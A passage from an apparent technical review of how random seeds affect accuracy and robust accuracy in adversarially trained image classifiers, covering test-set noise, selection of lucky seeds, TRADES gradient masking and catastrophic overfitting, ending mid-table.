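Ordinary training takes much less compute than adversarial training, so the spread in accuracy across seeds can be measured far more precisely. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 and 64 epochs, with 60,000 runs for each length. After 64 epochs, the average clean accuracy was 94.42% and the standard deviation was 0.15 points. With so many runs, the sampling uncertainty of that standard deviation is below 1% of its value.

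| Epochs | Standard deviation (points) | Gap between best and worst run (points) | Gap expected for a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 13.2 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The last column uses the expected gap between the best and worst of 60,000 normally distributed results, which is about 8.6 standard deviations. The agreement is good for the two longer schedules. After four epochs of training, the extreme runs lie further out than a normal distribution predicts, so the multiples above may understate the gap for very short schedules.

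Jordan's results also show why the gap between the best and worst runs means little without the number of runs. The gap was 1.4 points across 60,000 runs with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Ten runs with the same standard deviation would typically span less than 0.5 points.

Measured spreads for multi-step adversarial training range from 0.14 to 0.39 points, or roughly one to two and a half times Jordan's 0.15 for standard training. The ten-run studies support Gowal and colleagues' remark that adversarial training is noisier than standard training, since the 95% intervals for their spreads start at 0.16 or above. The interval for Wu and colleagues' baseline runs from 0.12 to 0.58, which is too wide to show whether its spread is larger than Jordan's. The networks and schedules also differ, and part of the difference in spread probably arises because many more images are borderline at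 51% accuracy than at 94%.

### Why are some spreads larger than others?

The largest multi-step figure is probably so high because Patil and colleagues tested on only 1,000 images, a tenth of the usual number. If the seed affects different images more or less independently, using a tenth as many images multiplies the standard deviation by the square root of ten, about 3.2. A standard deviation of 0.20 points on the full test set would then become 0.63 on 1,000 images, close to the 0.61 they measured.

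SNAP's noise layer also adds some variation at test time. The network averages its predictions over eight noisy copies of each image, and ten tests of one trained model gave clean accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. If those tests used all 10,000 images, the standard deviation on 1,000 would be about 0.3 points. The small sample and the noise account for most of the variation beyond what other studies found across seeds.

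SNAP's short schedule of 50 epochs may not explain its spread. Jordan's experiment is good evidence that short schedules increase the spread in ordinary training, because nothing else important changed between his settings. But nearly all of the reduction from longer training came within the first 16 epochs, and going from 16 to 64 lowered the standard deviation by only 0.04 points. Whether the spread levels off at a similar length in adversarial training is a guess.

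The 2020 and 2021 runs of Gowal and colleagues don't show a simple relationship between training length and spread either. The 2021 runs had the larger measured spread. They lasted 400 epochs instead of 200, but they used bigger batches and so made only about 19,000 weight updates, compared with 78,000 for the 2020 runs without extra images. The 2020 runs with extra images also made only about 19,500 updates, but their spread was 0.25 points, almost the same as without the extra images.

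The 2021 runs used weight averaging and still had a spread of 0.39 points. Averaging might make runs more alike by smoothing out the fluctuations of the last updates, but it can't remove differences that arose between runs much earlier in training, which may explain the spread. The 2021 runs also differed from the earlier ones in their use of TRADES and their activation function, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of averaging.

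Model size and the choice of attack are just as hard to separate. The ResNet-18 runs have smaller spreads than the runs with the larger WRN-28-10, but the ResNet-18 results come from PGD and the WRN-28-10 results from stronger attacks. None of these studies varies the network size alone or reports the same set of runs under both PGD and AutoAttack. AutoAttack's own randomness can't explain the difference. Independent standard deviations combine through their squares, so adding AutoAttack's spread of about 0.02 points to a seed spread of 0.23 leaves the total at 0.23.

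One-step training looks noisier than multi-step training. Its pooled spread is 0.51 points, with a 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.74 if all ten settings share one true spread. The multi-step figure is 0.27, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.34 under the same assumption. These intervals don't overlap, so the number of runs is unlikely to explain the difference. The weaker training attack may be responsible, since it also allows some one-step runs to collapse, but the limits on the attacker differ between the two groups too.

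Clean accuracy can vary much more than robust accuracy across the same runs. In Gowal and colleagues' ten runs without extra images, clean accuracy was 84.85 ± 1.20%, a spread five times that of robust accuracy. With extra images it was 90.93 ± 0.25%. The difference in spread is far too large to be due to chance, even with only ten runs. Early stopping may explain the larger spread, because it selects weights by robust accuracy, and clean accuracy can still be changing then. However, Wu and colleagues also stopped early, and the clean accuracy of their baseline had a standard deviation of less than 0.1 points. A small spread in robust accuracy therefore does not show that clean accuracy is equally stable, and a paper that reports both needs a separate error bar for each.

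## Is a lucky seed a more robust model?

Suppose that ten runs of one training method average 50.8% robust accuracy and the best reaches 51.3%. That run may have produced a more robust model, which would also do better on new images. Or its model may be no more robust than the other nine and just happen to get more of the 10,000 test images right. The seed standard deviation can't distinguish these explanations, because all the runs use the same test images. In ordinary training, luck with the test images accounts for almost all of the spread between runs. Nobody appears to have published a check of whether this also holds for adversarially trained networks, but such luck would be enough to explain the spreads that researchers have measured so far.

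### Lucky seeds in ordinary training

Jordan used the 60,000 runs per training length to check whether lucky seeds also do well on new images. CIFAR-10's test set is shuffled, so Jordan split it into 5,000 odd-numbered and 5,000 even-numbered images. If some seeds produce better models, the runs that do well on one half should also do well on the other.

After 64 epochs, runs that did well on one half of the test set hardly did better than average on the other half. The best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points above average on the other. Given the spread between runs, they would be about 0.26 points above average on the half used to pick them. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. After very short training, however, a run's accuracy on one half was a good guide to its accuracy on the other.

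The same independence holds between individual images. Of the 60,000 networks trained for 64 epochs, 36.2% classified test image 776 correctly and 60.7% classified image 796 correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would be expected to get both right, and 21.83% did. Among the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed from the rate expected under independence by more than two percentage points.

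Independent errors lead to a simple formula for the spread. Let $p_i$ be the per-image success rate, the share of runs that classify image $i$ correctly. Over many runs, the result on that image is a coin flip with variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. The variances of independent flips add up, so the measured accuracy $A_s$ varies between seeds with variance

$$\text{Var}_s(A_s)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)$$

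Images that every run gets right or every run gets wrong contribute nothing to this sum. An image that half the runs get right contributes the most, 0.25, so the spread comes from borderline images. For the 64-epoch runs, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. For the four-epoch runs, it predicts 0.22, far below the measured 0.56.

The excess over the formula reveals real differences between models. A model that is truly better gets more images right of every kind, so its successes on different images go together. In statistical terms, the results on two images have a positive covariance over runs, and the variance of true accuracy equals the average covariance between two randomly drawn images. The measured variance on a test set contains the $n$ single-image variances plus the covariances of all $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs. Subtracting the single-image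 part and rescaling gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of true accuracy:

$$\widehat{\text{Var}}_s(R_s)=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{Var}_s(A_s)-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)\right)$$

The square root of this quantity, called the true spread below, is the standard deviation that the runs' accuracies would have on unlimited new images. It was 0.033 points for the 64-epoch runs, so the variance of their true accuracy was about a twentieth of the variance on the test set.

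This result agrees with *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021), which found that repeated runs are roughly calibrated as a group: among the images that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% are cats. Disagreement between runs still tracked the test error when that error was as high as 50 to 60%. Jordan proved that if runs are calibrated, their accuracies must vary on a finite test set. With two classes, suppose a share $q$ of runs labels an image positive. Calibration means that such an image is positive with probability $q$, so the average error on it is $2q(1-q)$, while the variance between runs is $q(1-q)$. The variance of accuracy on $n$ test images is then the average error divided by $2n$, plus a usually tiny term for the true spread. This formula almost perfectly predicted the spreads Jordan measured on 511 two-class tasks made by regrouping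 the CIFAR-10 classes.

### When seeds do produce better models

Jordan found the same pattern in 1,000 runs of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. But there were exceptions, one of which was unstable training. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an older language model, 1,000 times each to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller model, BERT-Base, behaved like the image classifiers. The larger one, BERT-Large, is known for unstable fine-tuning, and its runs differed greatly in true accuracy.

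| Training | Spread on the test set (points) | True spread (points) | Share of the variance that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 | 5% |
| ImageNet, 100 epochs | 0.118 | 0.034 | 8% |
| BERT-Base | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-Large | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

Repeating the training and keeping the best model is worthwhile for BERT-Large and the four-epoch runs, because most of that model's advantage will persist on new data, but it is almost useless for the other three.

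The other exception was shifted test data, meaning images of a different kind from the training images. Jordan tested the same 1,000 ImageNet models on three such sets. The true spread was 0.18 points on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, and 0.26 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. It was only 0.07 points on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set meant to match the original. Jordan could not explain why the models differed more on unfamiliar kinds of images.

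The spread in test-set accuracy can be a poor indicator of real differences between runs. When Jordan doubled the learning rate from its best value, the spread on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance of true accuracy rose fivefold. A handful of runs would have been too few to detect the change.

### What the formula implies for robust accuracy

Jordan measured accuracy on unattacked images, so applying these results to robust accuracy is an inference. The algebra carries over because, as Jordan points out, the proofs behind the estimator don't assume a particular definition of error, so a successful attack can count as one. But it doesn't show whether the errors of adversarially trained networks are close to independent.

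Suppose for now that, within a run, whether one image is robust is independent of whether any other is. Consider a training method for which 35% of the attacked test images are robust in every run, 35% are robust in no run, and each of the remaining 30% is robust in half of the runs. The average robust accuracy is 50%. Of the 10,000 images, only the 3,000 borderline ones contribute to the spread between runs, each with a variance of 0.25. The number of robust images then has a variance of 750 and a standard deviation of 27, which is 0.27 percentage points of robust accuracy.

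This matches the rough figure of 0.27 points from repeated runs of multi-step adversarial training. The exact match is a coincidence because the 30% is an assumption, but changing that assumption doesn't affect the result much. The seed standard deviation would be 0.22 points with 20% borderline images and 0.32 points with 40%. Luck with borderline images could therefore produce spreads like the measured ones even if every run were equally robust.

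The example also shows how the seed relates to the test-set sampling error. At 50% robust accuracy, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 0.50 points on 10,000 images, or a variance of 0.25 squared points. This variance splits into two parts:

$$\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. In squared points, the example gives

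$$0.25=0.075+0.175$$

The 0.075 comes from the seed, which determines whether the model is robust on each borderline image. The 0.175 comes from the choice of images, since another test set could contain more always-robust images and fewer never-robust ones.

Averaging over several runs reduces only the seed part. With $k$ runs, the variance of the average is $0.175+0.075/k$.

| Runs averaged | Standard error (points) | 95% half-width (points) |
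|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Unlimited | 0.42 | 0.82 |

Ten runs take ten times as much compute as one and narrow the interval for the method's robust accuracy by only about 15%. Only more test images could narrow it much further.

Combining the seed standard deviation (0.27 points) with the binomial standard error (0.50) as if they were separate would also be a mistake. If errors are independent, the resulting 0.57 points counts seed variation twice, because the binomial variance already includes the coin flips on borderline images. Only the true spread between models should be added. If that spread is as small as Jordan's 0.033 points, the total stays at 0.50, and one run measures the training method's accuracy almost as precisely as that of the model it produced. If the whole 0.27 were a real difference between models, the total would be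 0.57, and the 95% half-width would grow from 0.98 to about 1.1 points. How much of the seed spread is real therefore matters little for a single method's figure, but it matters much more to someone deciding whether to keep the best run.

### Do adversarially trained networks behave the same way?

Several groups could test this directly with little work beyond what they have already done. They would record which test images the network still classified correctly under attack in each run, then apply Jordan's estimator or the odd/even split. No one seems to have published such a result for PGD-trained networks, or per-image success rates across seeds.

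The closest image-by-image data compare models trained with different methods. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, attacked 17 published robust models on the CIFAR-10 test set with a component of AutoAttack. All 17 models classified the same 3,319 attacked images correctly, and all 17 misclassified another 2,471. On the other 4,210, some models were correct and others were not. If the number of correct models per image were spread evenly from 1 to 16 across this mixed group, the formula would give 0.27 points, and no other pattern could give more than 0.32. These models differ in method and in overall robustness, so runs that differ only in seed should agree on more images. The data support the picture of large groups of always-robust and never-robust images with a borderline group between them.

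Image difficulty seems to vary more between runs in adversarial training. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang et al., 2021) ranked CIFAR-10 images by their average loss during training, from 0 for the hardest to 1 for the easiest, and measured how far an image's rank moved between two trainings. When both trainings used the same settings, the average shift was 0.019 on clean images and 0.086 on PGD-attacked images, against 0.375 for random rankings. These same-setting figures presumably compare repeated runs, although the paper doesn't state this. Even under attack, then, most of an image's difficulty stays the same from run to run. Loss rank is only a rough proxy for whether a model classifies an image correctly under attack.

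Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, found a related effect on unattacked images, where two models trained at the same attack strength agreed less often as that strength increased. Some of their pairs had different architectures, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of seeds. More disagreement means more borderline images and a larger spread in accuracy on a finite test set. It doesn't mean that one model is better, since two models can disagree on 2,000 images and have the same accuracy.

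Jordan's theoretical explanation, unlike the formula, does not carry over to attacked images. Jordan proved that, for ten classes, a calibrated group of runs must have a variance of at least the average error divided by $10n$. With 100% error on 10,000 images, the standard deviation would have to be at least 0.32 points. But an undefended network gets every attacked image wrong in every run, so the standard deviation of its robust accuracy is zero. Calibration fails because the attack pushes each image toward whichever wrong label it can reach, so the share of runs that predict "cat" is no longer a fair estimate of the chance that the image shows a cat. Errors under attack may still be independent, but calibration is not a reason to expect that.

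#### Early stopping

Early stopping is a more practical reason for doubt, because it may keep weights from a point when the network was still changing quickly. Jordan's schedules all lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of training. In the experiment by Rice and colleagues, the best point came shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, about halfway through training. Gowal and colleagues report a later peak for their WRN-28-10, after 75 of 90 minutes, when the learning rate had already fallen twice, so their models should be closer to Jordan's fully trained networks.

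By chance, one run could also stop at weights whose true robust accuracy is a few tenths of a point below its best, while another stops closer to its best. The resulting difference between the runs would be real and would show up on any test set.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021) provide indirect evidence on early stopping in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*. They trained networks on different halves of the training data and measured how much the predictions for each image varied. Stopping at epoch 100 instead of 200 reduced this variation when the training attack was weak. This suggests that early stopping makes the prediction for each image depend less on chance, but the measure sums the variation image by image and doesn't show whether predictions for different images shift in the same direction. It also reflects changes in both the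 training data and the seed.

The repeated runs allow a stricter check. For a given average accuracy, the independence formula gives the largest seed standard deviation when all images have the same success rate, and that maximum equals the binomial standard error. For the clean accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' ten runs without extra images, the maximum is 0.36 points. The measured standard deviation is 1.20 points, and even the lower end of its 95% interval is 0.83. The ten models really did differ in clean accuracy, by far more than Jordan's did.

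So independent errors can't be taken for granted in early-stopped adversarial training. Robust accuracy may still be an exception, because early stopping picks weights near its peak, where stopping a little earlier or later changes it only slightly. The seed standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.39 points on the full test set are below the robust-accuracy ceiling of about 0.5, so they are compatible with independent errors but don't prove them. For one-step training, the pooled spread of 0.51 points is at or above the ceiling, which is 0.42 to 0.50 for the accuracies involved. Independent errors should give a spread below the ceiling, because many images are never borderline, so some of those runs were probably more robust than others.

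#### Attacked images as shifted data

Jordan's other exception may apply too, but it depends on how much test images differ from training images, not on how much attacked images differ from natural ones. PGD adversarial training uses attacked images throughout. AutoAttack's images differ slightly from those of a ten-step PGD attack, but surely less than drawings differ from photographs.

The shift is much larger for networks trained without adversarial examples. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) split 100 test inputs in half and compared the provable robustness of ten small networks of this kind on each half. The correlation between halves was at least 96.6% on handwritten digits, so a lucky seed there did produce a more robust model, but it was as low as 31.1% on images of Mars.

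Jordan's shifted sets had a true spread of 0.18 to 0.26 points. If adversarially trained networks had a similar spread, it would account for 44 to 90% of the variance between seeds when the standard deviation is 0.27 points. The available measurements can't rule this out, and a direct test with ten runs might not settle it either. To be significant at the 5% level, the measured variance would have to be about 2.1 times the value expected under independence, which corresponds to a true spread of about 0.29 points in the worked example. Even with 200 runs, the test could detect a true spread only if it were about 0.12 points or more.

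### What selecting the best run does to a result

The gain from training several models and keeping the best depends on whether seeds differ in true robustness. As noted earlier, the best of two, five or ten runs is expected to exceed the mean by 0.56, 1.16 or 1.54 standard deviations, respectively.

Researchers who pick the winning seed by its robust accuracy on the test set report this whole advantage. On new images, only a fraction of it remains, equal to the variance of true accuracy across seeds divided by the variance of test-set accuracy across seeds. The table assumes a seed standard deviation of 0.27 points and compares two spreads of true accuracy, one like that in ordinary training and one much larger.

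| Runs | Rise in the reported figure (points) | Real gain if the true spread is 0.03 | Real gain if the true spread is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.004 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.005 | 0.23 |

Even with the larger true spread, nearly half of the reported advantage would disappear on new images.

#### Ten thousand seeds

*torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) searched over 10,000 seeds, using each to train a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 30 seconds without adversarial training. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. With 500 seeds and twice the training time, the standard deviation was 0.20 points and accuracy ranged from 90.14% to 91.41%.

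The best and worst of the 10,000 seeds differ by 1.82 points, which is close to the gap expected by chance among that many runs (7.7 standard deviations, or 1.77 points here). Picard notes that many computer vision researchers would treat a 1.82-point gap as a significant improvement.

Picard concluded from the stable spread after convergence that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. But luck with a fixed set of test images also persists with more training, so a stable spread isn't enough to show this. Picard did not test whether the best seeds kept their lead on other images. Jordan did, using the same dataset and a similar network, and the best seeds lost nearly all of their lead. Because Picard's runs were short, real differences between seeds may have contributed more to the spread there, but the experiment can't show how much.

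Picard's warning about hidden searches holds either way. Researchers usually try many versions of a method before they publish one, and each version is also a new random draw. Keeping the seed number fixed doesn't prevent this. Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 at the start of training, and after 128 epochs the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Almost any change to a method will therefore change which borderline images the network classifies correctly, whether or not it improves the method.

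For example, suppose a group tries 20 changes to an adversarial training method, none of which has any effect, and picks the best by its robust accuracy on the test set. The best of 20 results is expected to be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With a seed standard deviation of 0.27 points, the group would report a gain of about half a point over the method's average.

#### Choosing the better of two runs on validation images

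Selecting the model on separate images avoids this inflation. Gowal and colleagues chose the better of their two models for each setting by comparing them on 1,024 validation images with a 40-step PGD attack. They then attacked the chosen model on the full test set. The validation images were not in the test set, so a model's luck on them could not raise the reported robust accuracy.

But the validation set was too small to identify the better model reliably. In the worked example, a seed standard deviation of 0.27 points on 10,000 images becomes 0.86 points on 1,024, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points from chance alone. If the true spread is 0.03 points, the two models typically differ by less than 0.05 points in true robust accuracy, and choosing the higher-scoring model gives the better one 51% of the time.

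Even with a true spread of 0.27 points, this procedure would pick the better run only about 60% of the time. It would raise true robust accuracy by about 0.05 points on average, well below the 0.13 points mentioned earlier for a perfect choice. The figures that Gowal and colleagues report for chosen models should therefore be close to those of a randomly picked run.

If the true spread is as small as in Jordan's fully trained networks, a larger validation set would not help much, because it would need nearly 700,000 images to shrink the chance difference between two runs to the size of the real difference. A second run is more useful as a safeguard against failed training. If one of the two models has lost most of its robustness, the gap will be many times the 1.2 points of noise, and 1,024 images will be enough to show it, provided that the attack is sufficiently strong.

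## When does the seed decide whether training fails?

For most of the methods discussed so far, changing the seed moves robust accuracy by a few tenths of a point. With some methods and settings, the seed also determines whether training works. The runs in these cases fall into two groups, one with ordinary robust accuracy and one far below it, so the mean and standard deviation over all runs describe neither group.

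### TRADES runs that only look robust

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 repeatedly with identical settings. The penalty weight $\beta$ was 3, each batch had 256 images and the learning rate stayed at 0.1. They kept the weights with the best robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack on validation images, then tested them with AutoAttack. Two of the seeds gave these results:

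| Attack | Regular run (%) | Failed run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 53.6 | 55.9 |
| PGD, ten steps | 24.4 | 28.7 |
| Square Attack alone | 24.3 | 12.2 |
| AutoAttack | 20.3 | 10.4 |

The failed run's accuracy is 4.3 points higher than the regular run's under PGD but 9.9 points lower under AutoAttack. Choosing the model with the higher PGD accuracy would therefore select the failed run. Clean accuracy is also higher in the failed run, so using it would lead to the same choice.

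Square Attack reveals the problem. Although it works without gradients, it fooled the failed model on far more images than PGD did, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. Li and colleagues therefore counted a run as failed if its accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least 8 points above its accuracy under Square Attack. They trained ten models for each setting and counted the failures:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Batch 128, rate 0.01 | Batch 128, rate 0.05 | Batch 128, rate 0.1 | Batch 256, rate 0.1 | Batch 512, rate 0.1 |
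|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The seed decided whether training failed in only three of the 15 settings, in the narrow range between safe and unsafe settings. In the other 12, either every run failed or none did. Small penalty weights, small batches and high learning rates all make failure more likely, and the number of classes matters too. With batches of 256, only one of 18 runs on CIFAR-10 failed, at $\beta=1$. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, all three runs at $\beta=3$ failed.

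At the default setting, the regular runs averaged 20.1% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the failed runs averaged 12.9% with a standard deviation of 3.4. If these groups are the three regular and seven failed runs in the table, robust accuracy across all ten is about 15.1 ± 4.5%. That combined figure obscures that the method reaches 20% whenever training succeeds. Under ten-step PGD, the same ten runs would average about 26.7%, higher than the regular runs alone.

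#### Why the failures happen

TRADES penalises the gap between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images. Li and colleagues argue that the network can learn to shrink this gap by making its loss surface so jagged that gradient steps no longer find the harmful alterations.

They tracked this with a measure called the first-order stationary condition:

$$\text{FOSC}(x^k)=\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla\ell(x^k)\rVert_1-\langle x^k-x^0,\nabla\ell(x^k)\rangle$$

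Here $x^0$ is the clean image, $x^k$ the image after $k$ attack steps, $\ell$ the loss and $\epsilon$ the limit on the change to each pixel value. The result estimates, from the gradient at $x^k$, how much more the attacker could raise the loss within that limit. In one failed run, this estimate rose sharply at epoch 102 of 200, while accuracy under ten-step PGD changed only slightly. In some epochs, the model classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones.

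An experiment supports this explanation. When Li and colleagues replaced the training attack with ordinary PGD, which works against the true label instead of the clean prediction, the failures almost disappeared and AutoAttack accuracy was 20.0%. Clean accuracy fell by about 3 points.

Some runs recovered without intervention, which Li and colleagues call "self-healing". In one of them, the measure fell nearly to zero at epoch 142, while accuracy on clean training images dipped slightly. They suspect that a difficult batch caused a large weight update, which moved the network out of the jagged region. A run can therefore count as failed or regular depending on which epoch its weights come from.

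Their remedy imitates this recovery. They compute the measure after every epoch, and if it exceeds a threshold, they add random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. They also don't select weights from any epoch above the threshold. With the seeds that had failed before, the remedy gave an AutoAttack accuracy of 20.0 ± 0.3%, the same as in regular runs. But the comparison doesn't separate the effects of its two parts. Excluding the masked weights alone might have recovered much of the lost accuracy, since the run described above was healthy for its first 100 epochs.

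All ten runs at the default setting failed even with adversarial weight perturbation, a common addition that also trains against small harmful changes to the weights.

### Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training

Single-step methods save time by attacking each training image with one large gradient step instead of about ten small ones. They are prone to catastrophic overfitting, a term from *Fast is better than free* (2020) for a sudden drop to 0% in robust accuracy under PGD. Rice and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from the robust overfitting described earlier, which is a gradual decline.

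*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collapse often happens within a single epoch and attributes it partly to the fixed step size. The model can lower its training loss by becoming robust only at the few points that such a step reaches, while alterations of other sizes still fool it.

In some settings, training collapses with every seed tried. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three runs of a common single-step method collapsed when trained with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The method's final accuracy was 76.6% against the one-step attack and 0.00% against PGD.

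Two of the repairs tried on another method each worked in only one run out of three. The table lists a final AutoAttack accuracy of about 20.8% for both. This can hardly be an average over three runs when two collapsed, so it probably comes from the stable run. Readers who overlook the column of stable runs would take it for the typical result.

#### Two successes and two failures

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a new single-step method, using four seeds. Two runs averaged 50.67% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the other two scored 7.57% and 7.48%. The mean of the four runs is 29.1%, with a standard deviation of about 25 points, but no run came within 21 points of that mean. As with TRADES, the failed runs had higher clean accuracy, at about 92% compared with 80% for the other two.

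One failed run would have passed an ordinary validation check, with 59.2% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 25.6% under 50-step PGD. Pan concludes that the model had memorised the validation distribution. The difference in attack steps may also explain part of the gap.

To prevent collapse, Pan added a guard that keeps a running average of the weights. If validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value, the guard replaces the current weights with the average. All four guarded runs succeeded, with a robust accuracy of 50.45 ± 0.20%. But the guard activated in only one of them. The other seed that had failed without the guard reached 50.40% without activating it, so something else must have prevented the collapse. Pan notes that adding extra measurements during training changes which seeds collapse, so no seed number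 is safe or unsafe in itself.

Two runs that used the same seed and were identical for the first 18 epochs are better evidence for the guard. With a threshold of 8 points, the guard acted in time and the run reached 50.61%. With a threshold of 10, it acted one epoch later and the run ended at 7.94%.

#### Recovering a failed run from a mean and standard deviation

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared 21 training methods with three seeds each. For one method, ELLE, they report an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.46 ± 25.27% on CIFAR-10. If two of the three runs had about the same accuracy, the third differed from them by about $\sqrt{3}$ times the standard deviation, which implies two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Two failures and one success would require a run above 61%, but no method in the benchmark averages more than 50.5%.

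The same calculation for the other attacks gives a consistent picture:

| Attack | Reported result (%) | Two regular runs (%) | Failed run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.74 ± 3.46 | 52.7 | 46.7 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 48.89 ± 5.98 | 52.3 | 42.0 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 47.19 ± 8.82 | 52.3 | 37.0 |
| AutoAttack | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 47.1 | 3.3 |

The last two columns are estimates. They suggest that the failed run trails the others by only 6 points under ten-step PGD but by about 44 points under AutoAttack.

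A small standard deviation doesn't rule out failure, because all the runs may have failed in the same way. The benchmark reports a robust accuracy of 37.28 ± 0.30% for the simplest single-step method. When Pan retrained this method under the benchmark's settings, it collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with all three seeds. The benchmark figure is still 37% because weight averaging and selecting the best epoch preserve some of the robustness. By comparison, multi-step PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.49 ± 0.15%.

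### Large differences in certified robustness

Seeds can also produce very different results without splitting the runs into two groups. Le and Cao studied certified robustness, the share of images for which a program called a verifier can prove that no alteration within the limit changes the model's prediction. They trained ten four-layer ResNets on MNIST, the dataset of handwritten digits mentioned earlier, and stopped training each one when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. They then ran a verifier on the first 100 test images, allowing five minutes per image.

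| Limit | Mean certified robustness (%) | Standard deviation over seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |

The standard deviation of clean accuracy was only 0.057 points. Le and Cao also list 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reports a confidence interval. The largest gains in these papers range from 2.04 to 9.85 points. Le and Cao call such gains "likely unconvincing" because they are all smaller than 28.9.

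The missing intervals are a weakness, but the MNIST experiment provides little evidence of how wide they should be. Its networks had ordinary training, which does not optimize for provable robustness. The listed papers propose ways to improve certified robustness, and methods that train for it directly may well vary much less between seeds.

The chosen limits also lie where mean certified robustness falls steeply, by about 30 points for each 0.001 added to the limit. A spread of 28.9 points could therefore arise if the limit that each network can withstand varied by only about 0.001, or 14% of 0.007. Nearly all the networks would score close to 100% at a much smaller limit and close to 0% at a much larger one, so the spread would almost vanish in both cases.

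The contrast with clean accuracy is partly a result of the design. Every run stopped at the same test accuracy, so the clean accuracies had to be similar. The runs may also have stopped after different amounts of training, which could have changed their robustness.

Testing on only 100 images matters less for MNIST, where the binomial standard error at 54.3% accuracy is 5.0 points, far too small to explain a spread of 28.9. It matters more for the Mars images, where the spread at five of the six limits tested was 4.9 to 6.3 points, not far above the 4.2 to 5.0 points that independent sampling of the test images could produce. Le and Cao compared the published gains with the sixth and largest spread, 11.8 points. That spread was significantly larger than a gain of 8.5 points ($p=0.046$) but not than one of 9.85 ($p=0.17$). Because they chose the largest of six spreads, even the first result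 is doubtful.

### Fluctuation between epochs of one run

A large ± can also come from a single run whose robustness changes from one epoch to the next. Rice and colleagues report ± 0.41 points for CIFAR-10 over the last five epochs, which happens to be close to the spreads other researchers measured across seeds. For ImageNet, they report a mean robust error of 85.5% ± 8.87 points.

Neither value shows how much the result would change with another seed. Consecutive epochs share initial weights and almost all their training history, so they may be much more alike than separate runs. They can also differ more than separate runs do if the weights are still changing quickly or the error is rising steadily.

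When training on CIFAR-10 included additional images that a classifier had labelled automatically, the final error was 47.1 ± 4.32%, compared with 40.2% at the best epoch. Rice and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to fluctuation that continued after training had converged. The choice of 10,000 test images could produce a spread of only about half a point, so the model's true robustness must have changed between epochs. Early stopping is valuable in such a case, and a result from the last epoch depends heavily on when training ended.

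### How many runs does it take to notice a rare failure?

If a share $q$ of runs fails, the chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-q)^n$. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with $n$ successes, at the one-sided 95% level, is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs, all successful | Highest compatible failure rate | Chance of seeing no failure if one run in ten fails |
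|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 63% | 73% |
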